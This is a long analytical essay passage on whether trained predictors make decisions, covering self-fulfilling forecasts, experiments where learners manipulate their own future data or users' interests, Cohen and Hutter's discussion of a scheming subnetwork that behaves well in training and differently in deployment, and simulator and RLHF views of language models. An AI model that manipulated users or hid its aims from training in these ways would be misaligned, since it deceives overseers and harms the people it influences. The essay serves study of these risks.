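### Which self-fulfilling answer does training reach?

The best-known worry about the training of predictors comes from Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes the story as one about a forecasting system that is built to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world. One character fears that the system might bring about a miserable future simply because it would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". Later, a cluster of connections inside the machine is found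 to be planning strategically, and the learning algorithm keeps it because its information is useful. The story therefore places the choosing both in the pressure towards low error and in a planner that developed inside the predictor.

The collection also cites a real case of making people more predictable, the introduction of permanent surnames, which helped states tax and conscript them. But the push for this came from officials, not from a forecasting method.

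*Predictors as Agents* argues that accuracy alone could lead a trained system to choose. It imagines a powerful model that learns to predict the video from a camera in an AI laboratory, where the researchers read its predictions. Since the predictions affect what the camera sees, an accurate model has to find a fixed point, a prediction that still comes true after the researchers read it, and there may be several. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce her colleague Bob, Bob may spread rumours about her and provoke her into doing it. If it predicts that she will support him, he may make peace with her, and then she does. The essay concludes that the model would give whichever prediction it scored best on.

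The author later decided that this was wrong. Suppose a model gives future A a probability of 70% and future B a probability of 30%, outputs one of them at random with those probabilities, and people then bring about whichever it outputs. A will happen 70% of the time, which matches the model's prediction. Even if B is much easier to predict in detail, training does not increase B's probability. It only improves the model's account of whichever future happens. The author still expected training to favour futures that are simpler for the model to learn, but not through the kind of optimisation the essay had described.

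The bank with one fixed point shows why the retraction is right about one kind of training and wrong about another. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each internal number would affect the loss and moves the number in the direction that lowers it. Gradient descent normally treats the outcomes in its data as given, so if a program announces p, training holds the true probability q fixed, and the slope of the expected squared error is 2(p − q). When the program announces 0.4, the true probability is also 0.4, so the slope is zero and training stays there.

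But q depends on p, and when that is included, the expected loss at this bank is 0.2 + 0.1p, which rises with p. A cruder procedure that tried out announcements and kept whichever lost less would find that 0.3 loses 0.23 and 0.4 loses 0.24. It would keep lowering the number until it reached 0, though it would need many banks to detect such a small difference. The finished program could be the same in both cases except for one stored number, which it prints on request. Such a program didn't choose 0 over 0.4, but the trial-and-error procedure did compare them and keep the better one.

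Lukas Finnveden drew a similar distinction in a discussion below John Maxwell's essay *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). He pointed out that gradient descent treats the data as constant, whereas a method that tries things until something works would probably end up looking for fixed points. He also agreed that a predictor probably wouldn't learn to look for fixed points if it trained only on data it couldn't affect and was then frozen. Such training has consequence invariance, since no update depends on the effects of the predictor's outputs.

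Even without trial and error, the balance between self-fulfilling answers can shift. The 70/30 split in the example stays constant only because A and B are both perfectly self-fulfilling. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy described a case in which predicting B always leads to B, but predicting A leads to A only 99% of the time and to B otherwise. The predictor doesn't model its own influence and only estimates how often each outcome happens. Each time it refits itself to the latest results, A's share falls by 1% of its current value. From 70%, it would fall to about 26% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. Kosoy argues that the predictor must end up always predicting B.

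The process ends with the prediction that most reliably reproduces itself, even if another would score better, so its apparent preference for the more predictable future needn't be a real one. In a constructed variation, predicting A always leads to A, while predicting B leads to B 99% of the time and to A otherwise, and the details of A are much harder to forecast. The process then ends with A every time, though the predictor would have scored better with B.

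Demski added that people can do some of the optimising. When someone often acts as predicted, his behaviour becomes a little more regular, the predictor learns the regularities, and the predictions that work best as suggestions become established. Together they find a self-fulfilling prediction, though neither is searching for one. Demski thought that a predictor good enough to anticipate this process might carry out part of it in its own calculations.

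### When an outer loop picks the winners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether the training method changes what a learner does with its influence. They gave learners simple tasks that could be done well in two ways, either as intended or by changing the learner's own future data.

In the paper's prediction task, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the loss on the present step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no variation on the next step and will be easy to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a prediction of just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present loss and saves 1 on the next step, so a learner that minimized its total loss over the two steps would make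 that prediction.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to sacrifice current accuracy to make later predictions easier. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same loss but added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20% and slightly changes every learner's training settings. With large populations, the learners often did learn to sacrifice current accuracy, and they did so more often when the outer loop made these changes more frequently.

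The other task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to count only the present reward, so they should always defect. Learners trained without the outer loop nearly always defected, but those trained with it often cooperated.

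The learner's whole policy in this game is one number, its probability of defecting. It has no model of the next round and cannot compare two moves, so the finished policy fails nearly all of the four conditions for a decision suggested earlier. The outer loop comes much closer to meeting them. It has many learners to pick from, measures how each performed, ranks them and copies the winners because of the ranking. It represents that the cooperators did well, but not why. The example of engineers who train fifty forecasters and keep the one whose banks stayed open works in the same way, except that here a few lines of code make the selection.

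Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation by moving each learner to a different copy of the task at every step. If a learner accepts a worse result now to make the next step easier, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. This swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with only ten learners and an outer loop that acted at every step.

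Cooperation can also arise without an outer loop. Population-based training produced it even when learners were judged on a single step, which is too short for the investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the training was picking up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time and is now receiving the reward for that. They tested this without an outer loop, using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move from experience. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

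If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner tends to repeat its last move, so it mostly defects after defecting, which gets it −0.5, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which gets it 0. Its estimates for the two moves can therefore end up almost equal. This learner, a table of averages, makes the same mistake as the evidential agent that gives up harmless smoking, so engineers can't rule out this behaviour just by designing a learner to ignore the future.

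The last experiment used a toy news site in which a recommender tries to predict what users will click. Showing someone an article makes that type of user more interested in the topic, and users who dislike what they see come back less often. Over 20 paired trials, recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner and changed their users' interests faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. When equally accurate recommenders were compared, those with the outer loop had changed their users more than those without it if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was lower. Moving the learners between copies of the site didn't solve the problem here.

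Krueger and colleagues tested tiny systems in worlds they built to be exploitable, so the results are weak evidence of how often large models would behave this way. The experiments do show that the same learner with the same loss function can exploit its influence or ignore it, depending on how people train it.

### Search inside the trained predictor

Training might also produce a predictor that does its own choosing. According to one argument, a predictor has to choose what to compute, and the more general it is, the more often it has to choose. Training rewards it for choosing well. If it later becomes able to improve its accuracy by influencing people or taking over more computers, the argument goes, it will probably treat those as further ways to predict accurately.

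In their undated draft *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reject this for programs that learn to predict what a human would do next. They allow, for the sake of argument, that such a program contains a part that directs its attention and aims at accuracy. To do that, this part needs some model of what its choices lead to. The model could be narrow, so that its choices affect only the present calculation and everything stops when the calculation ends, or wide, so that its choices change the state of a computer on Earth and might therefore affect the rest of the world.

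Both models fit the system's whole history so far, because its choices have never visibly affected anything outside the machine before the calculation finished. Cohen and Hutter argue that the narrow model is much simpler, so the wide one would get little weight.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model requires extra complexity, even if a program that predicts humans must model the Earth anyway, including the computer it runs on. Planning requires knowing what would follow from choices one doesn't make, and a description of the Earth contains only the choices the program actually makes. To consider others, the program would also need a rule for how a hypothetical choice changes the contents of a particular machine, which adds the complexity.

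This is a good argument about predictors that learn from fixed records of human behaviour, the kind Cohen and Hutter set out to discuss. It is weaker for a predictor that trains on the results of its own published forecasts. At the bank with a fixed point of 0.4, the true probability under a narrow model would stay at 0.4, so the expected loss from announcing 0 would be 0.40, but the actual loss is 0.20. If the program ever tried such announcements, its record would be evidence for a wider model.

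Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a program that can simulate people making plans must contain the ability to plan, and that this ability might find that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only produces a plan. It might work out which emails to send and which payments to make to get some computers built, but if the plan stays in memory as part of a simulation, no one sends the emails.

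The most elaborate version of the worry adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this version, a part of the network with its own goal predicts well during training so that training won't change it, then acts differently once people start using the network. Cohen and Hutter reply that to predict well, the network must already contain something that works out what the human would do. During training, the scheming part only has to approve that answer every time. They argue that this job is trivial, so training should remove the scheming part or put it to better use. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive.

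Their replies do not refute the more modest claim. A trained predictor may well choose between calculations, as the pressure model in the earlier example did, and that choice can be a real decision about its own work. To choose a report for its effect on depositors, the predictor must also represent the report as something that changes the world.

### Does a predictor need a model of itself?

Maxwell argues that predictors won't represent their own reports in this way by default. If engineers give a learning algorithm data about itself, it looks for patterns as it would in any other data. Its model of the world might include a machine that makes accurate forecasts without identifying that machine as "me". He calls such a predictor a dualist.

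Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who thinks that a company's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, which would make it wrong. She drops it and looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell argues that this checking and searching are additional to prediction. A program that only maps data to a forecast has no mechanism for doing either, so it would give the same forecast even if publishing it would make it wrong.

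Hubinger objected that training favours simple networks. If a predictor's data contain enough information about it that it has to model itself, the network will contain its predicting machinery twice, once for making predictions and once as part of its model of the world. A network that used one copy for both would be simpler, and would in effect have identified itself. Maxwell answered that a compression program isn't especially good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger replied that the comparison fails for modern networks, because training produces nearly everything about how they predict.

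Hubinger and Maxwell didn't resolve this question, and simplicity arguments alone probably can't. Hubinger's argument applies only to predictors whose data reveal a good deal about them, and a small weather program's archive would not. Maxwell assumed that the data stay fixed while the predictor works, and he offered no guarantees for a predictor that can observe its own predicting as it works.

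## Can a system predict its own output without deciding it?

A predictor that can observe its own predicting may have to predict its own output. For people, predicting what they will do differs from deciding what to do, although both produce a belief about their own future. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines a volunteer with a chip in his brain through which neuroscientists control his thoughts. They tell him they plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime, and because he believes them, he predicts that he will go. Someone who decides to go for a walk also expects to go, but she bases that expectation on her reasons for walking rather than on evidence that she is likely to go.

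A computer program can be in the volunteer's position. If an engineer runs a deterministic program twice on the same input, the first run perfectly predicts the second. The forecast may fail, though, if the program also receives it as input. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the possibility that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and even if she never chooses at random. She could, for instance, do the opposite of whatever forecast she hears. But a system doesn't need to be free to do this. A one-line program that reads a forecast of its output, "yes" or "no", and prints the other word will make every such forecast false.

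### Betting on what you are about to do

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that someone who is deciding what to do has no use for probabilities of her own choices. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version of this claim, that she can't be certain she will take or reject a given option, from a strong version, that she can't give her options any probabilities at all. Both versions concern only the choice she is making now, and Levi allowed that she can predict her future choices as she would anyone else's.

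The main argument relies on the idea that bets reveal probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays 200 if it rains, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. Your betting rate for rain is then 90/200 = 0.45, and on this approach that is also your probability of rain.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, applies this to a choice between two options. In a constructed version, Anna can take the train, which is worth 10 to her, or the bus, which is worth 6. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that costs 4 and pays 5 if she takes the train. She now has four options:

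| | Takes the train | Takes the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Doesn't buy it | 10 | 6 |

Her best option at any price below 5 is to buy the ticket and take the train. At exactly 5, she would get her money back. The most she would pay is therefore 5, so her betting rate is 5/5 = 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will take the train.

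Under the weak version, the bus is then no longer an option for Anna. The same would happen in every choice, so only the best options would count as options, and a theory on which people should choose the best one would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that Anna should have a probability for taking the train while she is deciding.

Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, uses bets on the worse option. The bus is worth 4 less to Anna than the train. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if she takes the bus would gain her 5, which is more than the 4 she loses by not taking the train, so she should buy the ticket and take the bus. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 would gain her only 2, so she should refuse it. Both tickets cost two thirds of what they pay. If she had a betting rate for taking the bus, she would treat them alike, so she has no such rate.

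### What the bets fail to measure

Rabinowicz objects that Anna may doubt whether she would take the train after buying the ticket. If so, she won't pay 5 for a ticket that can't benefit her and might lose her the money. Being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do either alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but if he isn't sure that he will swerve, he shouldn't accelerate.

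Levi replies that Anna can't have this doubt while she is choosing how to travel. "Buy the ticket and take the train" is one of her options, and an option is something she is sure she will carry out if she chooses it. If she wonders what she will do after buying the ticket, she isn't choosing how to travel, so nothing prevents her from predicting what she will do.

Levi seems right about the packages, but Rabinowicz's broader point still holds. Offering Anna the ticket gives her a new reason to take the train, so it changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Similarly, a warm thermometer changes the temperature of a drop of water, but the drop had a temperature beforehand. The philosopher James Joyce took the same view. He accepted that ordinary bets can't reveal the probabilities of one's own acts, but concluded that this makes those probabilities only "difficult to measure" (quoted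 in Liu and Price 2019, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*).

Rabinowicz describes a bet that could, in principle, reveal Anna's probability of taking the train without influencing her choice. Anna promises to trade a ticket that pays 5 if she takes the train. The price is set, but she has no idea whether the bookmaker will make her buy or sell, so the promise gives her no reason to favour either the train or the bus. If her probability of taking the train is 0.8, the ticket is worth 4 to her. At a price of 3 she would lose 1 on average if she had to sell, and at a price of 5 she would lose 1 on average if she had to buy. If she judges the promise by its worse side, she will make it only at a price of 4, which reveals the 0.8. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely completely ignorant of which side they will get.

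A language model computes a probability for each possible next word before a separate step picks one. Anyone with access to the program can read these probabilities without inferring them from bets. A system can therefore have probabilities for its own next output. Levi could still say that the model isn't deliberating, or that it doesn't use these probabilities to evaluate its options.

Levi thinks the probabilities a deliberator assigns to her own acts are useless, because she can't use them to work out what her options are worth. He says he never thought them incoherent. Spohn argues similarly, but more simply, that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is.

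Rabinowicz answers that the probabilities might still save effort, since there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option that you will almost certainly reject. They also help explain why some choices are unstable. In Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has forecast which city he will be in and is waiting there. The more he expects to choose Aleppo, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is there, so Damascus looks safer. But as he starts to expect to choose Damascus, Aleppo looks safer again. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a blanket ban on using self-predictions in deliberation, but argues for limiting their role.

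Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) objects to the gaps that the strong version would leave in people's beliefs. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will order red wine tonight. That probability is supposed to vanish when you open the menu and start to deliberate, and a new one is supposed to appear once you have chosen, although no evidence explains either change. The gap would also spread to other beliefs. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a probability for her worrying either.

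In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common and harmless. Miss Marple was 75% confident at breakfast that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. Saying she is 75% confident would now be misleading, but she hasn't reached a new figure. Liu and Price see deliberation as another case in which someone hasn't yet settled on an answer. They concede that one could instead describe Marple as keeping her 75% but flagging it as under review, and they think much of the dispute is about what to call a probability. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova says that Hájek refuted the bad arguments for the thesis but missed its most plausible version.

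A machine can be built with or without the ability to predict its own choices. Liu and Price imagine a man with a digital assistant, Siri, that estimates what he will do from his purchases and dinner reservations. Siri can give a probability for the choice he is making even if he can't. Whether the agent has a probability for its own choice depends on whether you count Siri as part of the agent. Engineers who attach a forecasting module to an AI agent would face the same question.

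### Deciding as a kind of prediction

The philosopher David Velleman holds nearly the opposite view from Levi's, that an intention is a prediction. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention*, he defines it as a prediction that makes itself come true, that the person holds because she wants it to come true, and that represents itself as a prediction of that kind. For example, you come to believe that you will take the train, and you take it because of that belief. The desire condition excludes cases like the insomniac who lies awake because he expects to. His expectation fulfils itself, but he doesn't intend to stay awake.

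On this account, people are free to believe different things about what they will do. In *Free Will XV*, Holton explains this as being in a position to affirm any of several incompatible propositions and be right whichever one affirms. Anna will take the train if she believes she will, or the bus if she believes that instead, and her evidence doesn't settle which to believe. In Joyce's model of deliberation, which builds on this idea, Anna's confidence that she will decide on the train rises and falls as the train looks better or worse, and she has decided when she becomes certain.

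One could object that the decision comes first and the prediction depends on it. A diner who tells the waiter "I'll have the salad" is ordering a salad, and she can predict that she will eat one only because she has ordered it. Elizabeth Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, but she didn't treat an intention as a prediction. In her shopping example, an intention is like the list a shopper buys from, and a prediction is like the record a detective makes of what the shopper buys.

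Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree less than they thought. Both accept that a deliberating person answers the question "What will I do?" by considering the reasons for each option, and can set aside evidence about what she usually does. Joyce calls the resulting state of mind a belief, while the tradition Levi belongs to does not.

A system's prediction about itself can come true because the system made it, but that doesn't show that the system decided anything. If someone asks a language model which number it is about to write and it writes "seven", the answer is correct, and "eight" would have been correct too. Liu and Price give a simpler example, a coin with a sentence on each face stating that this face has come up. The sentence that lands upwards is always true, but nobody thinks the coin decided how to land. On Velleman's account, the coin lacks the desire and self-representation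 that a decision requires, and a model that picks "seven" at random may lack them too.

### Two boxes

In its simplest use, a language model writes by picking the next word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, adding that word to the text and repeating the process. If the model gives the word "rain" a probability of 0.7, it will write "rain" with probability 0.7. In the earlier notation f(p) = p, so its forecasts of its own next word can't be wrong. A problem arises afterwards, when the word it picked becomes part of its input.

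*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a model that has learned to predict an expert's actions carries out its own predictions in the expert's place. In its example, one box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the expert knows which is which. In a modified version, the prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the expert picks the right box 90% of the time. The model has watched many such games but can't see what the expert knows.

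As a spectator, the model does well. Before the expert picks, it gives each box a probability of 0.5. If the expert picks A, it works out that

P(prize in A | A picked) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Now suppose the model itself has to play. It predicts that the expert would pick either box with probability 0.5, so it picks at random, and the result is A. If it conditions on this pick as if the expert had made it, it assigns a 90% probability to the prize being in A, just as it would have for B if it had picked B. Over 100 games, it would predict about 90 wins but get about 50.

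The expert's pick is evidence because the location of the prize influenced it. Nothing about the prize influenced the model's pick. If the model treats the pick as an intervention, the link from the prize to the pick disappears from the calculation, and

P(prize in A | do(A picked)) = 0.5.

The mistake grows if the boxes stay shut and the model has to pick again. Suppose each of the expert's picks is independently right 90% of the time. A model that conditioned on its first pick would choose A again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and two picks of A would make it 98.8% confident that A is right, although it had learned nothing. A model that treated its picks as interventions would still be 50% confident. Ortega and colleagues call the first model's error a self-delusion, and their remedy is to learn only from the effects of one's actions, not from the actions themselves.

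Observing the real effects of its actions doesn't necessarily correct a model's delusion. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that conditions on its own first pick raises its probability that this machine is the best from 0.2 to 0.6. If the machine then doesn't pay, the probability falls only to 0.33, which is still higher than before the model played. If the model had treated its pick as an intervention, the probability would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.08. In three runs of twenty rounds, the conditioning model mostly repeated its earlier picks and twice favoured the wrong machine. In three other runs, the intervening model tried more machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end.

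Conditioning is sometimes correct. If the model has access to everything that influenced the expert's choice, the pick adds no information about the prize, and both methods give the same answer. A sealed model that generates whole games, including what is in the boxes, should also condition on the picks it has generated, because the expert's pick matches the prize in 90% of realistic games. Conditioning on generated picks causes errors only when the real world determines the rest of the game.

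Treating an output as an intervention can still change the probabilities a model assigns to the prize's location. Suppose an assistant waits for the pick and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The pick now causes the prize's location, so even a model that treats its pick as an intervention should assign probability 1 to having picked correctly. The same records of picks and prizes could come from either arrangement, so the model needs information about cause and effect beyond those records.

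Ortega and colleagues think that language models can have the same delusion. People write with knowledge and intentions that the model can't observe, and it learns to infer these from their words. When it reads its own sentence, it may draw the same inferences. They illustrate this with an imaginary fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, and it agrees that the menu is tacos, but when he asks again, it says cheeseburgers again. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the hidden facts clear.

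One remedy is to train the model while it acts. The model picks a box, the expert reveals which one he would have picked, and the training procedure scores the probability the model gave to the expert's pick. The model's own pick stays in its input but isn't scored, and the model learns not to treat its own picks as evidence. This requires an expert who is available to answer. Ortega and colleagues show that records of past experts aren't generally enough, because once the model picks a different box from the expert, the record doesn't include what would have happened next.

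### Is an intervention a mark of deciding?

There is a good argument that a system treats its output as an intervention only if it takes an agent's point of view. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her act that outweighs any earlier correlation between such acts and the state of the world. Price writes that, to the agent, a free action is independent of everything except its effects. The two-box model treats its pick this way when it stops using it as a clue to where the prize is. Control engineers go further and assign no probability to the controller's choice, much as Levi would.

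But an intervention is also the right way to model many things that don't make decisions. If a die roll determined which box was picked, a spectator should treat the roll exactly as the model should treat its own pick. Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each movement command to the senses so that they can distinguish the body's own movements from outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. Presumably the brain can send these copies without making a decision each time.

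In the two-box game, the model picks a box at random, no matter which method it uses. It doesn't rank the boxes, so its pick isn't a decision by the four conditions suggested earlier. This is true whether its later belief is 0.9 or 0.5.

A system can also make a decision while wrongly conditioning on its own output. Suppose a scratch on box A raises the probability that the prize is in that box to 0.6, and the prize is worth 100 in A but 130 in B. This time the model works out what each pick is worth and takes the better one.

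| Method | Value of picking A | Value of picking B | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.93 × 100 = 93 | 0.86 × 130 = 111 | B |
| Intervening | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.4 × 130 = 52 | A |

Both versions compare their options and act on the comparison, so both decide. The first makes a worse decision because it treats its own pick as if an expert had made it. Treating an output as an intervention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding, though it is a correct way for a system to model itself as a cause.

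### Forecasting the effects of one's own forecasts

A program that forecasts bank failures needs to treat its own forecasts as interventions if people read them. In another constructed example, half of all banks are shaky and half are sound. For years, analysts who had seen the banks' accounts announced "danger" for 90% of the shaky banks and 10% of the sound ones, and "calm" for the rest. Announcing "danger" raised a shaky bank's probability of failure from 0.4 to 0.5 and a sound bank's from 0.1 to 0.2. A new program that can't see the accounts then replaces the analysts.

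| Announcement | Share of banks that failed after the analysts made it | Probability of failure if the program makes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| "Calm" | 0.13 | 0.25 |

If the program conditions on its own announcement, it will calculate that announcing "danger" instead of "calm" adds 0.34 to the probability of failure, when it really adds 0.10. It will also predict that 13% of the banks will fail if it announces "calm" for all of them, when 25% will. To be accurate, it must use the figures in the right-hand column.

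If treating an output as an intervention is a mark of deciding, then the program decides as soon as it uses that column, even if it then reports the most accurate number it can. It would follow that no predictor can accurately forecast its own effects without making decisions. Scientist AI would also be an odd case, because its designers use interventions to keep its influence out of its predictions.

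If an intervention is only a way to model a cause, the right-hand column is ordinary knowledge, and an economist who had never touched the program could work out the same figures for its announcements. The program would decide only if it chose an announcement by comparing the rows, for example by announcing "calm" because 0.25 is lower than 0.35. This is the better answer, but it isn't especially reassuring, because the column contains nearly everything needed to decide about the bank. A scaffold, the ordinary code around a model, could supply the rest with one line that announces whichever row has the lower number.

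The program can fill in the column without predicting which announcement it will make. It needs the probability of failure given each announcement, and as Liu and Price point out, Frank Ramsey thought that someone could have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having any definite degree of belief in the second. So even if deliberation did crowd out prediction, a deliberating program could still forecast the effects of each announcement.

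If the program will publish another forecast before the month ends, it has to predict its own later announcement, because the depositors will react to that one as well. Levi would allow this, since that choice is still in the future. But today's forecast may change what the program announces in two weeks, by changing what the depositors do in the meantime. A program that compared today's possible announcements by their effects on its later ones could make its future forecasts easier to get right.

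## When a language model predicts an agent, whose decision is it?

Engineers could use a language model to act for a bank even if the model only makes predictions. Suppose a bank is short of cash, and engineers give the model a log of the treasurer's morning that ends just before her next action. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 that she sold bonds, 0.3 that she borrowed from the central bank and 0.1 that she waited. A sampler, the code that picks one continuation at random according to these probabilities, picks "sold bonds". The scaffold around the model then turns those words into a sell order and sends it to the market.

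The bank has now sold its bonds, but it is hard to say where anyone decided to sell them. The model predicted what a treasurer would do, though no such treasurer exists. The sampler then drew an output at random from the model's predicted probabilities, and the scaffold carried out whatever it received.

### From a probability to a sale

The sampler is the weakest candidate, though its settings affect what the bank does. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the three probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so an engineer could make the bank sell bonds 78% of the time instead of 60% without changing the model. At a temperature of zero, the sampler always takes the most probable continuation. It then ranks the options, but only by how likely the treasurer was to choose them, with no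 information about how they would affect the bank.

A scaffold can do more. Suppose it also asks the model how likely the bank would be to survive after each action.

| Action | Probability that the treasurer takes it | Probability that the bank survives if she does |
|---|---|---|
| Sell bonds | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Borrow | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.70 |

If the scaffold acts on the sampler's draw without using the last column, the bank survives with probability 0.895. If it takes the action with the highest number in that column, the bank always borrows and survives with probability 0.95. This second system meets the four conditions suggested earlier for a decision. The model makes the predictions and one line of code ranks the actions, so the decision belongs to the model and the code together.

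When the scaffold only carries out the draw, nothing outside the model compares the actions by their results. Any such comparison must have helped produce the 0.6. The model might have reached that number because it learned from thousands of logs in which treasurers short of cash sold bonds. But if this bank's situation is new, the model may have to work out how each action would affect the bank and which one a competent treasurer would prefer. The model then compares the actions itself as part of predicting what the treasurer will do.

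Cohen and Hutter's defence of simulated plans was that nobody carries them out. Here the scaffold does.

### A character, a part or a situation

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus popularised the view that a language model is a simulator. On this view, the model resembles the laws of physics in a video game, and the treasurer is a character who lives under them. The model doesn't share her desire for the bank to survive, because it has no desires. People find this plausible because the same model will predict a different action, presumably with the same skill, if the log mentions that the treasurer has been stealing from the bank.

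Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe what chatbots do as role play. This lets people talk about a chatbot's beliefs and aims as they talk about Macbeth's, without attributing them to the performer. The comparison is imperfect because an actor has a life and preferences outside the play and can turn a part down, while a language model may have nothing comparable. Role play can also cause real harm, as it would if an actor playing a poisoner put real poison in the cup and someone drank it.

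Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, agree with janus that people can steer a predictor towards very different goals, but they focus on the world rather than the character. They compare a language model's training data to the view from a camera. The model has to infer what is happening in the world to predict what the camera will show. A prompt is an observation, and the model conditions on it by inferring what could have produced it. For example, a model that has little information about Hubinger and is given the news that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area might infer that he went home to his family, while one that has the information that he grew up there might infer that there had been an earthquake.

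Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable model could simulate only one author at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings. To continue the treasurer's log, for example, the model has to estimate what kind of bank it comes from and whether it is a real log. If the log reads like the opening of a thriller, the treasurer is more likely to do something dramatic. They worry most about prompts that lead the model to infer that an AI system wrote the text. The model would then predict what that AI would do, even if that AI had dangerous aims.

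On all three accounts, the aim of saving the bank belongs to the treasurer, but that leaves open whether a simulated decision is a decision. Simulating a clerk who multiplies 17 by 24 produces the actual answer, 408, whereas simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Deciding, as the four conditions describe it, is more like multiplying. If the model represents the treasurer's options, ranks them by what she wants and predicts "sold bonds" because of that ranking, then something inside the machine has met the conditions, even though the ranking used her values.

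The model's final output is still a prediction. The model might calculate that borrowing is best for the bank but give borrowing a probability of only 0.3, because treasurers often get this wrong. An agent trying to save the bank would have no reason to make borrowing less likely on account of treasurers' mistakes.

### What could post-training change?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Companies usually train it further, a stage called post-training, before they sell it as an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher.

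Many researchers think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the predictor into an agent of its own, because it changes how the model is graded. A base model is graded on how much probability it gave to each word that actually came next. RLHF typically grades a whole reply, so an early word can get credit for making a good ending possible. That rewards the model for steering its text towards a result.

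The mathematics allows another interpretation. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the procedure maximises expected reward minus β times that penalty (measured as a standard distance between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best possible tuned model gives a reply x the probability

P(x) = P₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where P₀ is the base model's probability, r is the reward and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model would answer a question politely 10% of the time, because the forums it learned from are rude. A polite answer earns a reward of 1, a rude one earns 0, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for polite and 0.9 for rude, so the tuned model is polite 45% of the time.

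By Bayes' rule, conditioning a predictor on a fact that is 7.4 times as likely when the reply will be polite as when it won't would give the same result. So one can describe the tuned model either as maximising a reward or as predicting text in a situation where politeness is more common. Hubinger and colleagues think that tuning with such a penalty can amount to conditioning, but they are highly uncertain whether models trained with RLHF are still predictors. The formula describes only the result of training that worked perfectly, and doesn't show how the network produces its replies.

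### Two behavioural tests

Hubinger has proposed two tests that could help tell a predictor from an agent. One is to give the model reliable information about what similar systems usually do. If the model is predicting what a helpful assistant would write, its answers should move towards what most helpful assistants write. An agent that is itself trying to help has less reason to change its answers in response to that information.

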